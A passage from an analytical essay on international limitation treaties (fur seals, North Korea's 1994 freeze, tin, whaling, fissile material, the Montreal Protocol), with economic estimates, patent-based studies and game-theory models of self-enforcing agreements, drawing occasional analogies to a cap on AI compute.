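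According to the UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia* (1911), Japan gave notice on 23 October 1940 to end the fur seal convention, which ended a year later. Japan complained that the enlarged seal herd was eating fish that its boats wanted. The herd's recovery had made the treaty a greater burden on Japan.

### North Korea, 1994

In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* describes the deal that ended the 18-month crisis in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear reactors, which could make plutonium for bombs, in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors.

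According to KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the American side of the deal, the freeze covered a working 5-megawatt reactor, two unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts, and a partly built plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. NTI, an American nuclear security group, lists the compensation as 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that, until the first new reactor was finished. The two new reactors, totaling about 2,000 megawatts, were due by 2003.

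The text in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* describes the oil as a way to "offset the energy foregone", and a rough calculation supports this. A power station burning 500,000 tons of heavy oil produces about 1.9 terawatt-hours of electricity. The three frozen reactors had a combined capacity of 255 megawatts, and running at 85 per cent of it for a year they would have produced:

255 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.85 ≈ 1.9 terawatt-hours

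North Korea received full compensation for electricity it was mostly not yet producing. The promised reactors were worth much more, with nearly eight times the capacity of the ones it froze. The other governments were paying to end plutonium production, because the frozen reactors, once complete, could have made enough for dozens of bombs a year.

The oil often arrived late, but about 3.5 million tons had come by the end of 2002. The United States paid most of the bill, roughly $400 million. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the cost of the power reactors, which fell far behind schedule. Workers poured the first concrete in August 2002, only a year before the original target for finishing both reactors.

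Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency stayed at the frozen sites and confirmed that the reactors were idle. But North Korea had begun a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework* quotes Joel Wit, the American official who had coordinated the deal's implementation, as saying that Washington knew of the cheating from 1998. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to the programme, which North Korea then denied. In December KEDO stopped the oil shipments and North Korea expelled the inspectors. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and restarted its reactor soon afterwards. In 2006 it tested a bomb, and KEDO abandoned the power reactors after spending about $1.5 billion on them.

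Critics say the deal rewarded a government that was cheating. Defenders reply that North Korea made no new plutonium at the frozen sites for eight years, and that the two larger reactors decayed so badly during the freeze that it never finished them. Both claims are true, and the freeze held until the payments stopped. The freeze's weakness was that it covered plutonium but had no way of detecting enrichment, which needs no reactor and is easier to hide.

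### Tin, 1956 to 1985

Tin-producing and tin-consuming countries signed a series of five-year agreements from 1956 to keep the price of tin steady. A manager bought tin for a buffer stock when the price neared an agreed floor and sold it when the price neared a ceiling. If buying was not enough, the sixth agreement allowed the International Tin Council to declare a "control period" and set how many tonnes members could export (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2007). Producers accepted lower sales because they hoped a higher price would more than make up for them.

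The sixth tin agreement took effect in 1982 without the United States, the Soviet Union or Bolivia, which had been leading members of the fifth (The Northern Miner, *Tin price shows steady strength after cartel's collapse*). Brazil, with some of the world's cheapest mines, also stayed out. The members cut their exports by nearly 40 per cent. The cuts held up the price for everyone, and Brazil more than tripled its output between 1980 and 1985. Demand was also falling, as can makers switched to aluminium, coated the inside of steel cans with lacquer and recycled more metal (WordDisk, *International Tin Council*).

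The manager defended the floor price by buying the unwanted tin with borrowed money. On 24 October 1985 he told the London Metal Exchange that he could no longer pay. The council defaulted on almost £900 million, according to *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986), and the price soon fell from about £8,900 a tonne to £5,500. *World Tin Producers Battle Glut*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that thousands of miners lost their jobs, from Bolivia and Cornwall to Thailand. British courts held that the member governments were not liable for the council's debts, and the banks and brokers eventually settled for about £180 million, so private lenders paid for much of the attempt to hold the price.

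Tin producers tried to limit exports again through a new association, but Brazil and China, which produced around 40 per cent of the world's tin, stayed outside. Thoburn found in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* that their sales did much to make the new limits ineffective. Members of the ozone treaty closed their markets to outsiders' CFCs, but tin importers kept buying from anyone, so outsiders could replace each tonne that members held back.

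### Whaling, from 1982

The International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits for whales, voted in 1982 to stop all commercial whaling from 1986. Many member states no longer hunted whales. Britain had stopped in 1963, the United States in 1971 and Australia in 1978, partly because vegetable and mineral oils had replaced whale oil. The ban cost these states nothing, and they offered no payment to the states that still had whaling fleets.

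The commission's rules let a member escape a decision by objecting to it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the whaling ban, according to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations. Japan later withdrew its objection after what IWMC, an opponent of the ban, calls "political deals with the United States". American law let Washington cut a country's fishing quota in American waters if that country undermined the whaling rules, and Japan's catch there was worth far more than its whales. The penalty worked only while Japan had a quota to lose, and American boats were taking over the fishing grounds. By the time Ronald Reagan withheld Japan's allocation in 1988, little of it was left.

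Japan kept whaling under another exemption, for scientific research, and sold the meat. *Japan objects to world body limits on whaling*, in The Sun (Malaysia), reports that Japan had killed more than 15,000 whales this way by 2016 and that the commission cannot police or punish. Iceland had not objected to the ban in 1982, so it left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the ban, and resumed commercial hunting in 2006.

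In its 1982 decision, the commission also promised to reassess whale stocks and consider new catch limits by 1990. SeafoodSource's *Japanese commercial whaling to resume in July* reports that since 1992 the commission's own scientists have asked to propose quotas for some stocks, and the members have refused. In September 2018 the members voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to lift the ban. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, though it gave up its hunts in the Antarctic. Scroll.in's *Japan to quit International Whaling Commission, resume commercial hunts from July 2019* reports that the vote prompted Japan to leave.

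Even so, the number of whales killed fell by more than 80 per cent, from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. The 2023 figure includes 294 killed by countries outside the commission and 550 that members took under objections or reservations or in breach of the rules. Some of the fall would probably have happened without a ban, because fewer people want the meat. Mongabay's *Japan resumes commercial whale hunting* (2019) reports that Japan was spending $46 million a year to support its whalers.

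### The ban on fissile material

Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile materials. In 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of these materials for weapons. The task went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides only by consensus. According to the Indian analyst Pandey (2026), the treaty has been deadlocked for more than three decades.

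Pakistan has been the main state blocking talks since 2009. According to Pacific Forum, its chief objection is that the proposed treaty would stop future production but leave existing stocks alone. Pakistan calls this discriminatory and says it would upset the balance in South Asia by making permanent what it sees as India's advantage in plutonium stocks. In a simplified example, one rival has material for 300 warheads, the other has enough for 150, and each can make enough for 20 more a year. If both stop now, the smaller power will have half as much as its rival indefinitely, whereas if both continue for ten years, the totals will be 500 and 350, and it will have 70 per cent as much.

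Japan's navy made a similar complaint about its 60 per cent ratio in 1922. Japan got a freeze on American bases in return, and nobody has offered Pakistan anything comparable. Any country with far fewer AI accelerators than the leaders would raise the same objection to a compute cap.

The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer make fissile material for weapons. They have more than they need, so they would sacrifice almost nothing under the proposed treaty. Pakistan wants it to include existing stocks, which would require a considerable sacrifice from them, and they resist this. China supports negotiations in principle but has not announced a halt. At the Conference on Disarmament, the American delegate pointed out that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that had not done so, according to CISS (2026), a Pakistani research institute.

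Wider nuclear diplomacy has not helped. A conference to review the NPT ended in May 2026 without agreement. Its president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the final document to delegates because he saw no consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* shows that the drafters had already removed or weakened a passage on dismantling or converting plants that make fissile material. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) described continuing divisions in disarmament and non-proliferation.

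### The cases side by side

The table sets these five cases beside the three main treaties. Most of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Substitute | Payment | Shared threat | Penalty for outsiders | Visible compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships, 1922 | Partly: cruisers and carriers | Concessions, no money | Partly: ruinous spending | Partly: American threat to outbuild | Mostly | Held until 1936 |
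| Missile launchers, 1972 | Yes: more warheads per missile | No | Yes: nuclear war | No | Yes | Held for its five years; later ceilings followed |
| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Yes, from 1990 | Yes | Yes: trade bans | Mostly, sometimes years late | Still in force |
| Fur seals, 1911 | Yes: hunting on land | Yes: share of skins | Yes: loss of the herd | Yes: closed markets | Mostly | Held for 30 years |
| North Korea, 1994 | Yes: oil and new reactors, but also enriched uranium | Yes | Partly: risk of war | Partly: threat of sanctions | Reactors yes, enrichment no | Collapsed after eight years |
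| Tin, 1956 | Yes, for buyers | No | No | No | Yes | Defaulted in 1985 |
| Whaling, 1982 | Yes | No | Disputed | Partly: American fishing quotas | Mostly | Catches fell by over 80%; three states went on |
| Fissile material | No | No | Disputed | No | Partly: enrichment is hard to see | Never negotiated |

The fur seal and ozone agreements have every feature in the table, and both lasted for decades. The whaling ban has fewer of the features and has also lasted, but three states went on hunting. The tin agreement and the proposed fissile material treaty lack a payment, a clear shared threat and a penalty for outsiders. The tin agreement failed, and the fissile material treaty was never agreed. Substitutes helped or hurt depending on the purpose of the limit. Replacements for CFCs helped the ozone treaty because it aimed to end the use of CFCs. Aluminium cans hurt the tin agreement because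 it aimed to keep tin expensive, and uranium enrichment defeated the purpose of the North Korean freeze on plutonium production.

Eight cases are too few to prove that these patterns are causal. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the cases cover at most eight of them. Fur seals and ozone both had payments and trade penalties, so the table cannot show whether either would have been enough alone. Events outside the agreements also affected how long each one lasted. For example, the fur seal convention ended about six weeks before Japan went to war with two of the other members.

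## What the freezes cost and caused: estimates and statistical studies

Eight agreements are too few to show how much difference a payment or a trade ban made. Economists can study the ozone treaty more closely, because it affected many firms, chemicals and countries, and there are records of prices, patents and ratification dates.

### What the United States expected to gain

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what the Montreal Protocol would cost the country and what it would save. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the law professor Cass Sunstein, compares the EPA's totals with a projection for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which industrial countries agreed to limit greenhouse gases. The Montreal figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in billions of 1990 dollars, but prices rose only about a fifth between those years.

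| Effect on the United States | Montreal, all members comply | Montreal limits, US acts alone | Kyoto, all members comply | Kyoto limits, US acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

Most of the benefit from limiting CFCs came from avoiding skin cancers. The EPA projected that without limits on CFCs there would be over five million skin cancer deaths and over 25 million cases of cataracts by 2165. A 50 per cent cut would reduce these to 200,000 deaths and two million cases.

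Since the cost falls early and most of the deaths lie far in the future, the result depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future gains. The EPA chose a low one. In a simplified example, suppose that the treaty prevents 4.8 million deaths, that all of them would have happened exactly 100 years from now, and that the government values each life at $3 million:

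| Discount rate | Value today of one life saved in 100 years | Value today of 4.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $414,000 | $1,990 billion |
| 5% | $22,800 | $110 billion |
| 7% | $3,460 | $17 billion |
| 10% | $218 | $1 billion |

On these assumptions the treaty is worth $21 billion at a discount rate of 5 per cent but not at 7. The real case for it was stronger, because many of the deaths would have come sooner. The choice of rate still mattered politically, because the Office of Management and Budget, which was sceptical of strict limits on CFCs, then told federal agencies to discount at 10 per cent. Sunstein reports that the White House's Council of Economic Advisers settled the dispute inside the Reagan administration with its own analysis, which put the costs far lower and the benefits far higher than expected. He concedes that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement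 look good.

The second column of the first table is the most relevant to why states join, because H in the opening section's inequality counts only the harm that a state avoids through its own membership. For the United States, H was at most $1,373 billion, since the other $2,202 billion depended on what other countries did. That was still 65 times C, so the United States needed neither a payment nor a penalty to make joining worthwhile.

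If the estimate was right, the United States should have limited CFCs on its own years earlier. It did ban most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, when cheap alternatives such as pump sprays existed. But when the EPA proposed freezing the remaining uses in 1980, American industry blocked it, and Congress did not regulate those uses until 1990. The health benefits were spread across the whole population and more than a century, while the costs fell on a few companies that would have had to compete with unregulated foreign rivals. An international limit removed the objection about foreign competition.

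### Why Kyoto looked different

The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03 degrees Celsius by 2100, partly because it set no limits for developing countries. Sunstein assumed that American cuts without the treaty would bring the United States no significant benefit.

The United States had agreed to cut its emissions 7 per cent below their 1990 level by 2008–12. Many other countries, he writes, had promised few cuts beyond those that economic change had already brought about, so the United States would have borne most of the cost. A fully global system of tradable permits would have let American firms pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere. In Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates, such a system lowers the American cost from $325 billion to $91 billion, still more than seven times the American benefit. It lowers the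 world's cost from $217 billion to $59 billion, which is less than the projected benefit of $96 billion. Trading could therefore have made Kyoto worth its cost for the world but not for the United States, whose participation mattered most.

Projected damage from warming varied widely between countries. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5 degrees of warming would cost India 4.9 per cent of its output, western Europe 2.8 per cent, the United States 0.45 per cent and China 0.22 per cent, while Russia would gain slightly. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, therefore had among the weakest incentives to join an emissions treaty.

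Sunstein calls all these numbers rough, and more recent work on climate damage has generally raised them. In a response to his article, Daniel Magraw argues that the comparison plays down how different the two problems are, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. In another response, Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan doubt that Sunstein's proposals would win American support, because they would raise costs at home without much increasing the benefits Americans perceive. They think the United States is more likely to act if it treats a climate treaty as insurance against catastrophe.

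Insurance is probably also the better analogy for limits on AI. The EPA could project skin cancers from exposure to ultraviolet light because it had data on both, but nobody has comparable data on the harm that a limit on AI chips would prevent.

### What industry forecast and what happened

Chemical firms started looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s. According to *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021), they gave up around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign that governments would require them. Shapiro and Warhit estimated in 1983 that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent.

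Cutting CFCs proved easier than either forecast suggested. World production and consumption fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade of the treaty. Sunstein writes that new technology brought the cost to the United States below the EPA's estimate of $21 billion, but he does not say by how much.

The forecasts are hard to compare with the outcome. The EPA estimated the cost of a 50 per cent cut, but the treaty's members replaced that cut with a full phase-out before it was due, so there is no actual cost to compare with the estimate. Prices are also a poor guide, because the United States began taxing CFCs in 1990 to make them more expensive.

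A large rise in the price of a chemical can also cost its users little. If a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs, a tenfold rise in their price adds $9 to its cost, or less than 2 per cent. The makers did not depend heavily on CFCs either. In 1986 DuPont produced about half of the CFCs sold in the United States, but they accounted for only 2.2 per cent of its revenue and 0.9 per cent of its employees. A firm whose main product is AI chips would lose far more under a compute cap.

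The Multilateral Fund had approved about $4.4 billion by the end of 2025, which is a partial record of actual spending for developing countries. The total is a minimum because it covers only costs that the Fund agreed to pay, but it is small for 35 years of work in 144 countries.

### Whether the substitutes already existed

The ozone treaty may have cost little because firms already had substitutes in 1987, or because the treaty made them develop substitutes. AI chips have no good substitute today, so the treaty offers encouragement for a compute cap only if the second explanation is right, since a limit could then come before the substitute.

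Sources disagree about whether the Montreal Protocol pushed industry toward substitutes or industry was already moving to them. Sunstein writes that American industry's position began to shift in 1986, apparently because of significant progress on safe substitutes. Elsewhere he writes that manufacturers had "already initiated a transition". The economist Geoffrey Heal and The New York Times have made similar claims. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty pushed industry in directions that it had considered impossible two years earlier, but his evidence was a handful of press articles. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann called the idea that substitutes were ready the most widespread myth about the Protocol.

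Both sides agree that chemists knew which molecules to consider as substitutes for CFCs. CFCs contain only chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Replacing some or all of the chlorine with hydrogen gives a similar chemical that harms ozone less or not at all. For example, replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Chemists had patented uses of such compounds in the 1930s, and firms were already producing HCFC-22 on a large scale in 1987, though worries about its toxicity limited where they could use it.

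Even when the molecule was already known, firms had to find out whether the new chemical was toxic, how to make it cheaply in bulk, and whether it would work with existing compressors and lubricants.

### Counting patents and articles

Dugoua tested the two explanations by measuring research on 14 substitute molecules. Twelve came from an industry-related scientific review of December 1988, and two from histories of the treaty. She collected the names of each chemical (HCFC-22 has 39 besides its usual one) and searched for them in 2.6 million American patents granted from 1976 to 2000 and 1.8 million scientific articles published from 1970 to 2000. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the 14.

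In the raw counts, the substitutes had few mentions before 1987 and no upward trend in patents. After 1987 the average substitute appeared in almost 30 more patents a year, a rise of about 550 per cent. But research on many chemicals might have grown in the 1990s for other reasons, so Dugoua needed a comparison group.

She used hazardous air pollutants, a list of chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law regulates because they harm health. Industry uses them in many of the same ways as the CFC substitutes, but they have nothing to do with ozone. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

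effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose patents mentioning an average substitute rose from 5 a year to 30, while patents mentioning an average comparison chemical rose from 6 to 10. The estimated effect would be 25 − 4 = 21 patents a year. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the treaty. Nobody can check that directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the treaty.

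Dugoua estimated 21 more patents a year for each substitute from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400 per cent on the pre-treaty average of 5.4. The estimate for articles was about 13 more a year, an increase of more than 500 per cent on the earlier average of 2.2. The effect became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles. That delay is plausible, since research takes time and journals take months to publish it.

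These percentages probably overstate the effect. Two in five patents in the sample mention more than one of the 14 chemicals, and this method counts such a patent once for each chemical it mentions, which turns 3,270 patents into nearly 6,000 observations.

Dugoua therefore ran a second test that counts each document once. It compares the 14 substitutes as a group with a "synthetic control", an average of other chemicals weighted to match the substitutes as closely as possible up to 1985. Any gap that opens after 1987 is the estimated effect. The substitutes had 84 more patents a year than the control from 1988 to 1992, an increase of about 135 per cent, and 49 more articles a year from 1988 to 1995, an increase of about 180 per cent. To see whether chance could produce such gaps, she repeated the test for each comparison chemical as if the treaty had covered it, and few showed gaps as large.

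| Method | Patents | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Change after 1987, no comparison group | +551% | +594% |
| Difference-in-differences | almost +400% | more than +500% |
| Synthetic control | about +135% | about +180% |

The second method gives the safer figure, and it still means that the number of patents more than doubled.

The choice of sample also affects the headline result. Without controls for the documents' subject matter, Dugoua's estimates were 16.5 extra patents and 7.6 extra articles, or roughly 300 and 350 per cent of the earlier averages. Her preferred estimates include the controls and are higher, but the controls themselves made little difference. The estimates rose mainly because the controls do not exist for years in which no document mentions a chemical, so the preferred version leaves those years out.

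### From the 2021 paper to the published one

The Review of Economics and Statistics accepted the study in June 2023 and published it as Dugoua (2025), *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*. The abstract keeps the main claim, that the Protocol increased research on alternatives, but gives no percentages. Dugoua (2023), *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, a manuscript dated three days before acceptance, has the same estimates as the 2021 version.

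The argument became more cautious in places. In 2021 Dugoua called the air pollutants an appropriate comparison group because their uses were "very similar". In 2023 she called them "potentially" appropriate and measured the similarity. On a scale where 1 means identical, three-quarters of the main comparison group scored 0.47 or less for the types of patents that mentioned them. She also cut a sentence in the conclusion crediting the treaty with almost all of the research on substitutes.

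According to the 2023 manuscript, 566 firms after 1987 patented inventions that mentioned the substitutes, and 87 per cent of them had never done so before. But the 13 per cent with earlier patents filed 57 per cent of the new ones, led by DuPont and Allied, two of the largest CFC producers. The companies that the treaty hurt most were also the best placed to sell the substitutes.

### Whether firms had hidden their inventions

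A sceptic could reply that patents only show when firms chose to reveal their work, and that firms may have had the substitutes by 1986 but kept them secret until the treaty created a market.

Dugoua argues that if firms had already invented substitutes and kept them secret, patent applications would have jumped in the months after the Montreal Protocol was signed in September 1987. Several firms were working on the same molecules, and once the treaty made them valuable, each had a reason to patent before a rival did. Her monthly counts show only a gradual rise. Secrecy would also have been difficult, because a firm had to test a new solvent or refrigerant with its customers.

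The test does not rule out all other explanations. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied filed patents that later inventors cited heavily, so those two probably had a head start on some technologies. There were never more than about 16 patents a month, so a modest burst would be hard to tell from noise. Firms also had reason to resume research in 1986, once they saw that regulation was likely. Work that began then would produce patents in 1988 and 1989, and some of it might have gone ahead even if the Montreal talks had failed. Research that firms did because they expected some kind of regulation would then be wrongly attributed to the treaty.

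Public alarm may also have contributed to the rise in patents, especially after March 1988, when scientists attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. Dugoua looked separately at six substitutes used only where consumers never see them, such as in industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of them also rose sharply, which suggests that firms were not mainly responding to shoppers. Alarm could still have led firms to expect tighter government rules and so to patent more.

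### How the two explanations fit together

I think the evidence supports each side about a different part of the phase-out. 

The first cuts were cheap. Firms could recycle CFCs, use them more sparingly, or switch to chemicals already on sale for a few uses, such as HCFC-22 in fast-food packaging. Replacing CFCs in air conditioners and refrigerators was harder because substitutes were still being developed. Patents on HFC-134a, which later became the standard refrigerant in cars, rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year in 1987–90. In 1987, firms could therefore achieve a 50 per cent cut but not a complete phase-out.

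This also fits the order in which governments acted. They failed to agree on a full ban in 1987 and agreed on one in 1990. Dugoua explains the change with a simple model in which cutting emissions makes later cuts cheaper:

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ × (1 − r)^qₜ₋₁

Here c is the cost of cutting one more unit, q is the amount cut, and r is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If r is 2 per cent, a cost of 100 falls to about 82 after a cut of 10 units and to about 55 after a further cut of 20. A target that was too expensive in the first period may be affordable in the third. Dugoua did not estimate r from data, so the model shows how a modest freeze could lead to a strict one, but not how fast. This kind of learning also depends on having possible substitutes to develop. Chemists in 1987 had a short list of promising molecules, but nobody has a similar list of replacements for AI accelerators.

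Her estimates combine the effects of the signing and ratification of the 1987 text, the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992, and the national laws that followed, so they cannot show what the original freeze and 50 per cent cut would have achieved on their own. Patent counts also measure research effort, not how much money the research saved.

### Whether the early cuts were voluntary

In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler compared the cuts in CFC emissions that countries made in the late 1980s with the predictions of a model in which each country acts alone, for its own benefit. They concluded that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that governments were willing to make anyway. The United States was their leading example, because the EPA had found that the benefits far exceeded the costs.

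The timing weakens Murdoch and Sandler's argument that early cuts were voluntary. Governments and firms knew by September 1987 that limits were coming, so a cut made in 1988 may be a response to the treaty even though no limit yet applied. The 1980 proposal also counts against the argument, since it gave the United States a chance to act alone on the expensive uses and it did not. The argument is stronger for aerosols, where several governments had acted on their own years earlier. Wagner re-examined Murdoch and Sandler's data and method in 2009, and they published a reply.

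Early responses to a treaty complicate any comparison of production before and after its limits take effect. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2005) studies these responses. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of a chemical a year and a treaty freezes output at 100 from next year. If firms stockpile and make 120 this year, production will appear to fall by 20 when the limit arrives, though the treaty has reduced nothing. If they have already begun switching to substitutes and make only 80, the limit will appear to have had no effect, though it caused the fall.

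### What made countries join

In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016), Ulrich Wagner studied when governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. In his model, each government's choice of when to join depends on how many others have joined. The treaty's bans on trade with non-members create this link, because a country that stays out stands to lose more of its exports of the banned products as more of its customers join. Wagner concluded that the trade measures promoted full participation, which supports the economist Scott Barrett's earlier argument that they solved the problem of enforcement.

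Governments may also join at the same time because something else has changed for all of them. The import bans, the promise of money from the Multilateral Fund and worse news about the ozone layer all came within about three years. Rich countries' ratification dates are even less informative, since they all fall between April and December 1988, before any trade ban applied. A statistical model can separate these influences only by making assumptions about how governments weigh them.

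Trade agreements offer many more cases. In the World Bank working paper *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements* (2021), Abman, Lundberg and Ruta combined a database of the agreements' provisions with satellite measurements of forest loss. Agreements without environmental clauses led to more deforestation. Specific clauses to protect forests or wildlife fully offset that increase, mostly in tropical developing countries. This suggests that conditions attached to market access can change what governments allow. However, governments that accept forest clauses may already intend to protect their forests. The researchers tried to correct for this but could not be certain they had succeeded. The clauses also bound countries that wanted a trade deal, which is easier than bringing in a country that prefers to stay outside.

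### Why warships and missiles have few such studies

Part of the reason is sample size. The ozone treaty has 198 parties and covers dozens of chemicals, and thousands of firms had to respond to it. The Washington treaty had five parties and the 1972 missile agreement had two. With so few parties, a researcher cannot separate the effect of a treaty from that of a recession, an election or a change of minister.

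A comparison group is also hard to find. The obvious one for battleships is cruisers, since the 1922 treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, but navies put some of the money they saved on battleships into them. If a navy had been building ten battleships and ten cruisers a decade, and after the treaty built no battleships and fifteen cruisers, difference-in-differences would give an effect of (0 − 10) − (15 − 10) = −15 battleships, though the navy had given up only ten. Dugoua worried about the same problem, and checked that three-quarters of the organisations that patented on CFC substitutes had never patented on the main comparison chemicals. A similar check would not help with battleships, because the same admirals and shipyards were responsible for both kinds of ship. Comparisons for the missile freeze have the same problem, since both governments responded by putting more warheads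 on each missile.

Benefits are even harder to measure. The EPA could estimate how many cancers a thinner ozone layer would cause and put a dollar value on them. The benefit of a weapons limit is a lower chance of war, and there have been too few wars between great powers to calculate that chance from experience. Governments also keep their plans secret, including what they meant to build without a treaty. That is why the Congressional Budget Office, when it studied the end of New START, estimated the cost of several possible American responses but not which one was likely. Studies of a compute cap will have to do the same, at least until a government adopts one.

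## What game theory predicts about costly agreements

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers can use it to study treaties even when there are too few for statistical analysis. They assume what each state gains and loses, then work out which agreements would last if every state followed its own interest. The conclusions depend on how accurate those assumptions are.

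No court can force a state to keep a treaty, so an agreement lasts only if each member prefers keeping it to leaving. Economists call such agreements self-enforcing. Lamberth and Scharre find that an arms agreement's legal status has little effect on its success, and that states mostly comply because they fear others will retaliate in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

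### Why only five states out of ten hold together

Suppose ten identical states could each stop making a harmful product. Stopping costs a state 4.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. Whatever the others do, a state that stops ends up 3.5 worse off than if it had carried on, so none stops. Yet if all ten stopped, each would gain 10 at a cost of 4.5 and end up 5.5 better off. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

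Now suppose some of the ten states form a treaty, whose members stop production only if that makes them better off as a group. Four members would gain 4 each and lose 4.5, so they would keep producing. Five members would gain 5 each and lose 4.5, so they stop, and each is 0.5 better off. The five outsiders also gain 5 each and lose nothing.

If one of the five leaves, the other four abandon the treaty and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to zero, so no member leaves. An outsider that joined would earn 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 instead of 5, so it stays out. A treaty of six would not last, because any member could raise its gain from 1.5 to 5 by leaving while the other five carried on.

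In the opening section's inequality, H is the harm that a state's own membership prevents. For each of the five members, H is 5, which exceeds the cost of 4.5, because the treaty would collapse if that state left. For a sixth member, H is only 1.

The stable group is always the smallest one for which restraint pays, so its size depends on the cost:

| Cost of restraint | Stable group | Gain to each state if all ten restrain | Share of the possible gain achieved |
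|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 50% |
| 7.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |

All ten states sign only when full cooperation is worth almost nothing to them.

The economist Scott Barrett found this pattern in more general models. In a version published by the FAO, the United Nations food agency, each of ten states chooses how much pollution to cut, and each extra unit costs more than the last. Each state would cut 40 units acting alone and 400 with full cooperation. A stable treaty has only three members, which cut 120 units each while the other seven states still cut 40. The treaty raises the ten states' combined net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the possible improvement.

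Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the stable group can include anywhere from none of the states to all of them. But when many states share a problem, most sign only if cooperation would achieve little more than they would acting alone. In a large group, one state's departure does the others little harm, so they have little reason to reduce their own efforts in response, and the leaver loses almost nothing.

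Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, also modelled states that meet year after year and can punish a defector later. He allowed only punishments that the other states would carry out rather than renegotiate. This model too predicts that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

A treaty can also attract members by requiring little of them. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, calls this "the easy way" to get countries to join and comply, and says the Kyoto Protocol essentially took it. Kyoto limited Russia to its 1990 emissions, but by 2005 Russia was emitting about 29 per cent less, so the limit required no cuts. Canada had promised to go 6 per cent below its 1990 level, but by 2005 it was 25 per cent above that year's level and faced no effective penalty.

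### A cheaper substitute

If a substitute cuts the cost of stopping from 4.5 to 0.9 for each of the ten states in the earlier example, a state that stops alone gains 1 at a cost of 0.9. Every state therefore stops without a treaty, and each ends up 9.1 better off than if none had stopped.

A partial substitute can make matters worse in this model. If the cost falls only to 1.5, the stable group shrinks from five states to two. Two states are now enough to make restraint worthwhile, so a third state can leave without causing the treaty to collapse. This prediction fits the ozone treaty badly. Members tightened the limits as alternatives to CFCs improved, and they did not leave. The simple model omits other reasons they stayed, including money and trade.

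### Paying another state to join

With the cost back at 4.5 and five states in the treaty, a sixth would lose 3.5 by stopping production. A payment of 3.5 would exactly cover that loss, and slightly more would make joining worthwhile. If the other nine states split the 3.5 equally, each pays 0.39 and gains 1 from the sixth state's restraint, for a net gain of 0.61.

But each of the nine would rather let the other eight pay, because the eight would still come out ahead at 0.44 each and the ninth would get its benefit for free. Contributors could keep dropping out until four were left, paying 0.875 each. Three would have to pay 1.17 each for a benefit of 1, so they would not contribute. Raising the money is therefore a smaller version of the original problem.

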